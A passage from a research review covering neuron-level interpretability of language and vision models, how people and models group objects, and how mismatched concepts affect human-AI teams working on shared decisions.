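Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final stage might think the neuron's inputs were unrelated.

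For language models, his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are still not understood. Three years earlier, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference. The way of counting may too, because a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

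The figure also depends on the weight given to weak activity, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that fires strongly (takes a large value) for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for a particular concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to produce ranges of activity that overlap little. The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether to describe a neuron by its strongest responses or by all of them.

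### Testing the descriptions

An essay that invites readers to look at neurons is easy to doubt, because people are good at finding themes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the claim testable. They examined whether the neurons of another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are sparse, describable and predictable.

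Researchers tested sparseness by switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions at any moment depend mostly on a small minority of strongly active neurons.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and sorted its activity into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. The concepts can be very narrow. For example, one neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%", but only where the phrase refers to the very rich.

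For predictability, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model then had to use the description in three ways:

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activity token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The experimenters switched the neuron off and put these estimates in its place. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
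- It wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text, but not from passages about Utah. The 73% figure comes from a harder test, because the estimates have to replace the neuron's actual output inside the model. Even in the range where descriptions work best, about a quarter of the repairable damage remains unexplained.

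Researchers can also study a neuron by its effect on the model's answer, rather than by what activates it. In the language models studied here, each neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these lists into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

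A neuron can look confused when judged by the inputs it responds to but clear when judged by what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention the name.

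The words "at once" limit the finding, because a neuron's contribution reverses when its activity changes sign. It might therefore support one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in the next. The result also depends on the translation method, the Jacobian lens. This method estimates how small changes inside a model affect its output, then averages those estimates over many positions in a text. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and they propose a corrected version of the lens.

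Shone and Dunlap also address the objection that networks spread facts over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person could read such a fact piece by piece, if there were not too many pieces.

### How much readable neurons explain

Models need many neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose with model size in all four families of ordinary, fully connected models, though only 1.4-fold in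 IBM's Granite family.

The group also questions the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. The test by Tigges and colleagues left out one block that is always active. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported. A different way of ranking the neurons lowers the share to 12%, so the model is still sparse by this measure, but less sparse than they reported.

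*Media Monitor* reports reactions from two critics of the essay who also doubt that readable neurons would explain the whole network. Potts, of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone might know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to say why 286,000 of them together produced a particular answer.

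testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares the Goodfire results with the reasons for starting such research in the first place. The hope was to explain harmful behaviour and to predict it before anyone met it, including in situations unlike the training data. A description based on how a neuron behaves in ordinary text may not hold in an unusual situation, which is also where a human partner would most need it.

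### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. They cite work in which several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

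In one demonstration, researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal numbers that tracked whether a sentence was favourable. Many appeared to do so. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 meaningless numbers pass this test by chance, and a standard statistical correction removes most of these false positives.

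A second method, called probing, is harder to correct. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, here the reviewer's opinion, from a network's representation. The probe scored better than chance on the random BERT. A random network transforms its input without erasing it, so the probe can still learn to detect a word like "dreadful". The probe's success proves the information is present but gives no reason to think the network uses it.

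Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and counting as discoveries only results that exceed those from the random network. When they did this for probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

Comparison with a random network is especially important for labels that people or AI judges give to neurons after looking at examples. It matters less for tests that measure damage to a model's predictions, because a random network has no useful predictions to damage. Tigges and colleagues also took a similar precaution by comparing neurons with random directions. But Méloux and colleagues warn that even experiments of this kind can support several incompatible explanations. Networks often contain backup pathways, so a component may matter even if switching it off changes nothing.

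### Labels for researchers and for partners

Suppose a researcher studies a bird classifier for a month and correctly labels one neuron "streaked breast". A birdwatcher using the classifier, with one photograph and perhaps a minute, needs to know whether that neuron was active for this bird and whether it affected the answer. A person or program also has to choose which few of the thousands of active neurons to mention, and a poor choice could mislead the birdwatcher even if every label were correct.

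A neuron can be easy to interpret even if what it detects is a poor basis for a classification. A neuron that detects anglers' fingers, for example, would be easy to label, and the label would be valuable because users could learn from it that the answer "tench" rested partly on the fingers. Neurons that detect patterns too faint for people to see would be much harder to label.

The uses researchers have tested so far mostly suit specialists. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. An auditor can spend days on one model and test each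 suspicion with experiments, which a doctor with a waiting patient cannot do.

MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes an interface that lets ordinary users look inside a chatbot's network before the chatbot has written anything. At that stage, the interface can only describe the chatbot's general tendencies, whereas a birdwatcher using an image classifier needs to know which features made it call a particular bird a song sparrow.

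## How people and vision models group the same objects

According to Premise 2, people reason about things in terms of their attributes. Psychologists have studied a version of this claim since the 1970s by asking people to list the properties of everyday objects. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues did this for categories at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. Rosch called the middle level the basic level, and people normally use it when they name an object. Among animals, the basic level for her participants was "bird" rather than "sparrow", though for a birdwatcher it might well be "sparrow".

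People do not use attributes like a checklist, however. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although both have feathers and lay eggs. Their groupings also depend on their purpose. A birdwatcher groups a song sparrow with other sparrows, while a farmer worried about seed might group it with mice. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites two classic findings. In 1977, Amos Tversky argued that distances between points cannot represent similarity, because people's judgements depend on the context and on which object they compare with which. But in 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can predict these judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

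Another weakness of attribute lists is that people may leave out properties they use without noticing. A better test would infer the properties from what people do.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without giving reasons or ratings. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out that the task avoids a problem with rating scales, which people interpret differently. Some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, are easy, while others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious answer.

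The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so researchers sampled them, collecting about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. To measure how much people agree, they also showed each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people. The answers varied so much that even a perfect model of people in general could predict only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

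A program can then work backwards from the choices to the properties behind them. It gives every object a short list of numbers, one for each dimension, and calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers dimension by dimension and adding the products. The probability that people will pair objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(k is odd) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

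where s is the similarity of a pair. Suppose there are two dimensions, "animal" and "flying", and the program has given a sparrow (1.5, 1), a horse (1.5, 0) and an aeroplane (0, 1). The similarities are 2.25 for sparrow and horse, 1 for sparrow and aeroplane, and 0 for horse and aeroplane. The formula then predicts that 72% of people will reject the aeroplane and 21% the horse, with the rest rejecting the sparrow.

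The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible. It keeps every number at zero or above and pushes most of them towards zero, so that only a few dimensions describe each object. As with the features of a sparse autoencoder, people name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it.

One widely used analysis of the THINGS choices has 66 dimensions. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, they include perceptual properties, such as "red" and "round", and conceptual ones, such as "animal-related". Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, judged that 62 of the 66 each fitted a single label. They found that 7 to 13 dimensions per object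 were enough to explain people's choices almost as well as all 66.

This is fairly good evidence for Premise 2, because nobody had asked the participants for attributes. The method favours short, tidy lists, but that alone cannot explain the result, because Du and colleagues got dimensions that nobody could interpret when they applied it to random representations. Still, some of the labels are much less natural than "striped". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists "decay-related or grainy" and "oriented or many things", which nobody would mention when describing an object to a colleague.

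### What people think they use

People may also be poor judges of which parts of a picture help them recognise it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, divided each of 300 photographs into 50 segments. They told online workers what the object was and asked them to click on the segments that helped identify it, most important first. The researchers also estimated which segments mattered most to three image classifiers. Other workers then played a guessing game in which the segments appeared one at a time, in either the human order or one of the machine orders.

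Players recognised 33 of the objects within the first five segments with the human order, and 62 with the order from Inception-ResNet-V2. With the orders from the other two networks, they recognised only 21 and 16. By the end of the game, however, the human order had produced the fewest correct guesses, 217 compared with 244 for the best network, VGG19.

Much of the networks' advantage came from context. For a picture of women in kimonos, people chose pieces of the garment, while the networks also chose faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more context than they realise. But the researchers had not asked the first group to choose segments that would help someone else guess, and people might have chosen differently with that instruction. If people do overlook their own use of context, a machine whose explanations used only the properties people mention would copy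 an incomplete account of how people see.

The networks also differed greatly from one another. On easy pictures, people picked 87% of the five segments that mattered most to Inception-ResNet-V2, but only 43% of those that mattered most to VGG19.

### The dimensions of a network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier that neuroscientists often compare with human vision. A classifier cannot answer questions about similarity, so they inferred its choices from its representations in the layer just before the output. For each triplet, they calculated the similarity of every pair and counted the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS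 objects. They then used the same procedure to find the dimensions behind the network's choices and the 4.7 million human choices.

The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who did not know the source of each dimension, classified it as visual (such as round, green or stringy), semantic (such as food or technology), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. The researchers found the same tendency in four other networks, including CLIP, where it was weaker, perhaps because CLIP learns from captions. The networks' dimensions were also harder to interpret.

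Even so, many of VGG-16's dimensions looked like human ones, and 12 people gave them ordinary labels. Mahner and colleagues checked in three ways whether the labels were right:

- They mapped which parts of a picture raised a dimension's score.
- They used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on one dimension.
- They edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved or changing the background around a manhole, and measured which scores rose or fell.

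The results mostly agreed with the labels, but they did not show how the network's animal dimension differed from the human one. The researchers found the differences by looking for pictures that scored high on one dimension and low on the other. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Its "string" dimension included objects that are not string, perhaps because they are thin and curvy.

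The first three checks missed this because they mostly used pictures that fit the label. This is probably the study's most useful lesson for anyone who labels network features. A doctor who read "animal-related" on a screen would have no reason to think of cages. The finding also supports Hewitt and colleagues' expectation that apparently shared concepts will differ on careful inspection.

These differences can exist even when people and the network give the same answer. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from the calculation to find which one mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions. Someone who judges a network only by its answers would therefore overestimate how much it has in common with people.

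This way of reading a network's choices may understate what the network encodes. The calculation uses the representation as it stands, so a weakly encoded property will hardly affect the result, even if the information is all there. In that case, the network would differ from people mainly in how it weighs properties. Another team's attempt to make models group objects as people do allows a partial test of this.

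### Teaching a model human similarity

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff belong to the team behind AligNet, a method for changing such groupings. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

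The obvious approach would be to train a model directly on the human choices. But THINGS has too few pictures, and a large model would memorise them and lose some of its other abilities. The team therefore used the human choices to build a teacher and let the teacher train other models:

1. **Teacher.** They took SigLIP-So400m, a model that had learned from pictures with text, and froze it. On top they trained a simple linear adjustment, which stretches and mixes the numbers of the representation so that the resulting similarities fit the human choices. It also had to reproduce how uncertain people were about each triplet.
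2. **Clustering.** They ran ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures through the teacher and sorted them into broad groups by similarity.
3. **Simulated judgements.** They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible answers.
4. **Fine-tuning.** They trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

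The fine-tuning step reduces the quantity

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 80%, the cat 15% and the fox 5%, and the student gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The quantity is then about 0.53, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns how close a call each triplet is as well as which answer to give.

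Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the first step, the linear adjustment, raised SigLIP-So400m's agreement with human choices on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the maximum possible for any model was about 67%. So most of the information that people use was already in the representation, but with the wrong weights. The same kind of adjustment raised the agreement of ViT-L, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's labels, from 34.8% to just 44.4%, so in that model weighting evidently explained only part of the mismatch.

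To test the students, the team collected a new set of choices from 473 people, called Levels. Coarse triplets contain pictures of three very different things, fine triplets contain three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets contain two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model chose the same picture as most people, before and after fine-tuning. The first five models are the same size but learned in different ways.

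| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| SigLIP (matching text) | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv1 (pictures only) | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 (pictures only) | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no fine-tuning | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
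| One person against the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

On coarse triplets, agreement rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, above the 62% for people. A model can exceed human agreement because of how the researchers calculated the scores. Suppose four of five people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. The researchers compare each person with the majority of the other four, so only the four who picked the starfish agree, and people score 80% on this triplet. A model that picks the starfish scores 100%. The fine-tuned models have therefore become good at giving the most common answer, which no individual always gives. This does not mean that they understand the objects better than people do.

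Human judgements also account for only part of ViT-B's improvement. Fine-tuning it with an unadjusted teacher, which had learned nothing from THINGS, still raised its coarse agreement from 36% to 56%, so part of what it had lacked was SigLIP's richer training. Adding the human choices raised agreement to 68%. DINOv2's agreement fell to 49% with the unadjusted teacher, so its improvement depended on the human choices.

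Fine-tuning also made the models better at learning new categories from one labelled picture per category, in 32 of 40 combinations of model and picture collection. The models performed better when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people do not, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

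The fine-tuned models were also more uncertain about the triplets that took people longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and about 0.5 afterwards. This could help a person who shares a decision with the model, if the model is uncertain where a colleague would hesitate. But it may not help in the cases where the person most needs a warning, which are those that look easy but that the model gets wrong.

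Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement with human choices and performance on standard machine-learning tasks, but they did not test human-AI teams making decisions with the fine-tuned models. Closer agreement with human similarity judgements should matter most to systems that support their answers by showing a person similar past cases. But much of the improvement is in broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, which a birdwatcher using a sparrow classifier does not need help with. The fine triplets are closer to expert work, and DINOv1 did not improve on them. The team also notes that its models do not account for context, that people's groupings may differ between cultures, and that human judgement has flaws that a machine might do better not to copy.

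### Multimodal language models

VGG-16 learned only from pictures and category labels. Models that also learn from large amounts of text might group objects more as people do, so Du and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Each model made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects. Gemini received the photographs, while GPT-3.5, which could not process pictures, received descriptions of the objects. The researchers then derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

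People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions when a match required a correlation above 0.2. When it required a correlation above 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human dimension. The shared dimensions included animals, food and technology. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 60 were easy to interpret for GPT-3.5 and 57 for Gemini.

The language models still differed from people, but by relying too little on appearance, whereas VGG-16 relied too much on it. They had no dimensions for red, white or black, but had separate ones for headwear, vegetables and livestock, which people tend to fold into broader groups. In one triplet, people seem to have chosen by the colour red and GPT-3.5 by whether the objects were protective. A network's groupings can therefore be too semantic for its human partner, as well as too visual.

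For GPT-3.5, the test itself explains part of this, since a dictionary definition of a fire engine may not mention its colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit across about 4,442 words. Models trained only on language matched people on the more abstract features of concepts, but not on those tied to the senses and movement. However, Gemini also lacked the colours, even though it was given the pictures.

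Du and colleagues also found that the way researchers obtain a model's choices can affect its measured similarity to humans as much as the model itself does. When they asked Qwen2-VL, a small multimodal model, to pick the odd one out, the object similarities derived from its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70. The correlation was only 0.42 when they calculated its choices from the representations in its visual part, as researchers must for a pure classifier. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two methods gave almost the same correlation, 0.51 and 0.49. Studies that rely on representations may therefore overstate the gap between humans and a multimodal system that a person can talk to.

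Both models in the main experiment are very old, and the limited evidence on later ones suggests that the gap has narrowed. In the table above, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, agrees with the majority on coarse triplets about as often as one person does, without any training on human similarity judgments. Size alone probably does not explain this. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, whereas its training data and training task had a large one. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was also a poor predictor of how it grouped objects (the correlation was 0.1).

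Among pure vision models, the dimensions that many networks share better match how people group objects. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a 2026 comparison of 162 models, split each model's dimensions into the half that recurred most often in other models and the half that recurred least. The more common half was easier to interpret and predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half. Both figures are far below the 67% ceiling, so even the shared dimensions account for only a modest part of human grouping.

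Prompting may be a simpler remedy than fine-tuning for models that accept instructions. Du and colleagues suggest telling a model which properties to attend to, such as "red" or "artificial". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* develops this idea by giving multimodal models a list of the human dimensions and asking them to reason from one or more of these before choosing. If an instruction to consider colour changes a model's choice to the human one, the model could already detect the colour but gave it too little weight. A person working with such a model could correct that mismatch with a one-sentence instruction if they knew which property the model had neglected.

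## How the mismatch misleads a person who works with a machine

Research on human teams supports premise 3, that a person and a machine need a shared description of the case they are deciding. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, 2026) point to flight crews and trauma teams, whose members can anticipate one another because they have similar expectations and know who knows what. Lou, Lu and colleagues (*Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, 2025) apply the same idea to teams that include AI.

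A birdwatcher who works with a classifier sees a photograph and the classifier's label, and either accepts the label or overrides it. To do this well, she has to judge when the classifier will be wrong, which she can do only if its errors correlate with something she can recognise.

### Knowing where the errors are

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The person's own idea of where that line runs is a mental model. (Other researchers use this term more loosely. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, describes its use as fragmented.)

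Suppose the birdwatcher identifies 80% of photographs correctly on her own. Machine A gets 90% right and fails only on dark photographs, which make up the other 10%. If she takes over for those and still gets 80% of them right, the team's accuracy is

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98

Machine B gets 93% of its answers right, but nobody can predict which ones will be wrong. The person working with it does best if she accepts every answer, which makes the team 93% accurate. If she overrode a random tenth of B's answers, the team's accuracy would fall to 91.7%.

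So the less accurate machine makes the better team. This would be true even if she were poor at dark photographs, as long as she got more than 30% of them right. But she has to know when the machine fails. Suppose she wrongly believed that machine A failed on blurred photographs, and a tenth of the dark photographs and a tenth of the bright ones were blurred. She would then replace machine A's answers on the blurred photographs, 90% of which were right, with her own, and the team would get 89% right overall, slightly less than machine A alone.

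Machine B's errors may follow a rule even if they look random. For example, it might fail whenever a faint pixel pattern, like those Ilyas and colleagues studied, points to the wrong species. An engineer could state that rule exactly, but the birdwatcher cannot use it because she cannot see the pattern. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, meaning that cases that differ for the machine look the same to the person. This is the most direct way the semantic gap harms teamwork. Errors can also look random because the model ignores rare exceptions or because the outcome depends partly on chance, and shared concepts would not help much with either.

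Even when a network uses features that people do not, people can sometimes recognise the conditions under which it fails. The pneumonia network that could distinguish between hospitals used clues a radiologist would ignore, but any doctor could act on a warning that it is less reliable at a new hospital. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users this kind of information, which developers gather by testing the system on particular groups of cases. The team then has a shared description of the errors, which is much less than Premise 3 requires.

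### The Marvin experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn an error boundary in a game about an assembly line. Online workers saw a series of objects, and an AI adviser called Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers couldn't judge the objects from experience and could earn a high score only by learning where Marvin failed.

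The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. They varied how simple the rule for Marvin's errors was, how consistently the errors followed it, and how many properties of each object the workers could see.

One worker learned in stages that Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake with a small red circle, the worker finally treated all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

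Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and round". Workers generally earned less when more properties were visible, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The researchers compared four versions of the task that varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. In three of them, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong on the others. The share of workers who made the right choice rose with practice in all three, though more slowly when Marvin was less consistent. In the fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The share who chose correctly stayed close to 50% and hardly improved with practice.

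The payments may explain part of that failure. In the fourth version, accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule was worth only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other three, so workers had little reason to learn the rule. But excluding the lowest scorers probably made learning look easier than it was.

The game also used coloured shapes and artificial errors, not a deep network. It supports the claim that people need errors they can recognise, but it does not measure how often the semantic gap makes real errors unrecognisable. There is still little evidence on this. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

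What people learn about a machine can also go out of date. Suppose an update to machine A fixes its errors on dark photographs but introduces errors on birds in flight, which make up 6% of photographs and are all in good light. The machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the birdwatcher keeps taking over in the dark and trusting the machine in good light, the team's accuracy falls from 98% to 92%. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore argues that updates should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues cite their own related experiments, in which a more accurate update could make the team perform worse.

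### Expecting a machine to classify as people do

People have expectations about a machine before they see it make any errors. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, argues that they tend to assume it works the way human intelligence does. The paper is a commentary, not an experiment, but it lists many ways this assumption could mislead someone who uses an image classifier.

People usually name things at Rosch's basic level, such as "dog", but ImageNet has more than 100 kinds of dog and no category for "dog" itself. A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore has to label an unfamiliar dog as a specific breed, such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever". A person who gave that answer would probably know a lot about dogs, so the user may credit the classifier with a precision it does not have. People can also often tell that a blurred shape is a person even when they cannot make out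 the face, so they may not expect the same blur to ruin a classifier's answer.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested a similar idea, which they call human projection, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. This effect was about half as strong as when other participants predicted a person's performance. Participants also lowered their expectations more after the model failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

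Judging from one answer how someone will do on another question makes sense for people, since someone who cannot add probably cannot do calculus. With a machine, it can lead the user to rely on it too much or too little. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all three. The user would have got fewer wrong answers from a model that was obviously good only at arithmetic, because they would have given it only arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues collected almost 19,000 judgements about how one answer changes people's expectations of another, and used them to estimate which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger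 models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose for them.

An error that no person would make can be especially damaging. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting and sometimes misunderstands them. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but only the first is a misunderstanding that a person might have.

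The researchers collected pairs of real conversations with a chatbot, Dewey, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one much less reasonable than the other. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents one conversation from each pair. The less reasonable errors reduced belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones, and trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the less reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Very few parents went on to use the chatbot, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the less reasonable errors discouraged people from using a good system.

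Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. More failures led to lower bids, but which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

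Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether errors match what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern in them. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people, but people know what they can do. In the diagram experiment, the pattern "fails on simple diagrams" was odd but about as easy to notice as "fails on complex diagrams". Dewey's misunderstandings may have had no pattern that parents could see, which would explain why the two studies disagree. If so, inhuman errors do most harm when they are also unpredictable, but these studies did not vary these two properties separately.

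### Stronger chess engines as worse partners

In the examples so far, the person has to predict the machine. A machine can also fail as a partner because it does not account for what the person will do next. Chess players who follow a strong engine's advice often run into this problem when they play the recommended move and then cannot find the right continuation.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured this with teams of two chess engines. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In "tag team" games, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. In "hand and brain" games, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak one chose the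 move.

The researchers built three strong partners that took Maia's weaknesses into account. One of them looked two turns ahead, considered every way the coin flips could assign those turns to the players, and picked the move with the best average prospects. It scored 66.5% when teamed with Maia in tag-team games against Leela and another Maia, counting a draw as half a win. It scored 14% when it played Leela alone at ordinary chess. The best partner in hand-and-brain games was Maia with a search program added, which scored about 60% in the team game and 0.5% alone.

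In tag-team games, the look-ahead engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing 1.37 percentage points of winning probability on average compared with 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. The look-ahead engine also set traps for the opposing Maia, so the scores overstate how much better it was as a partner.

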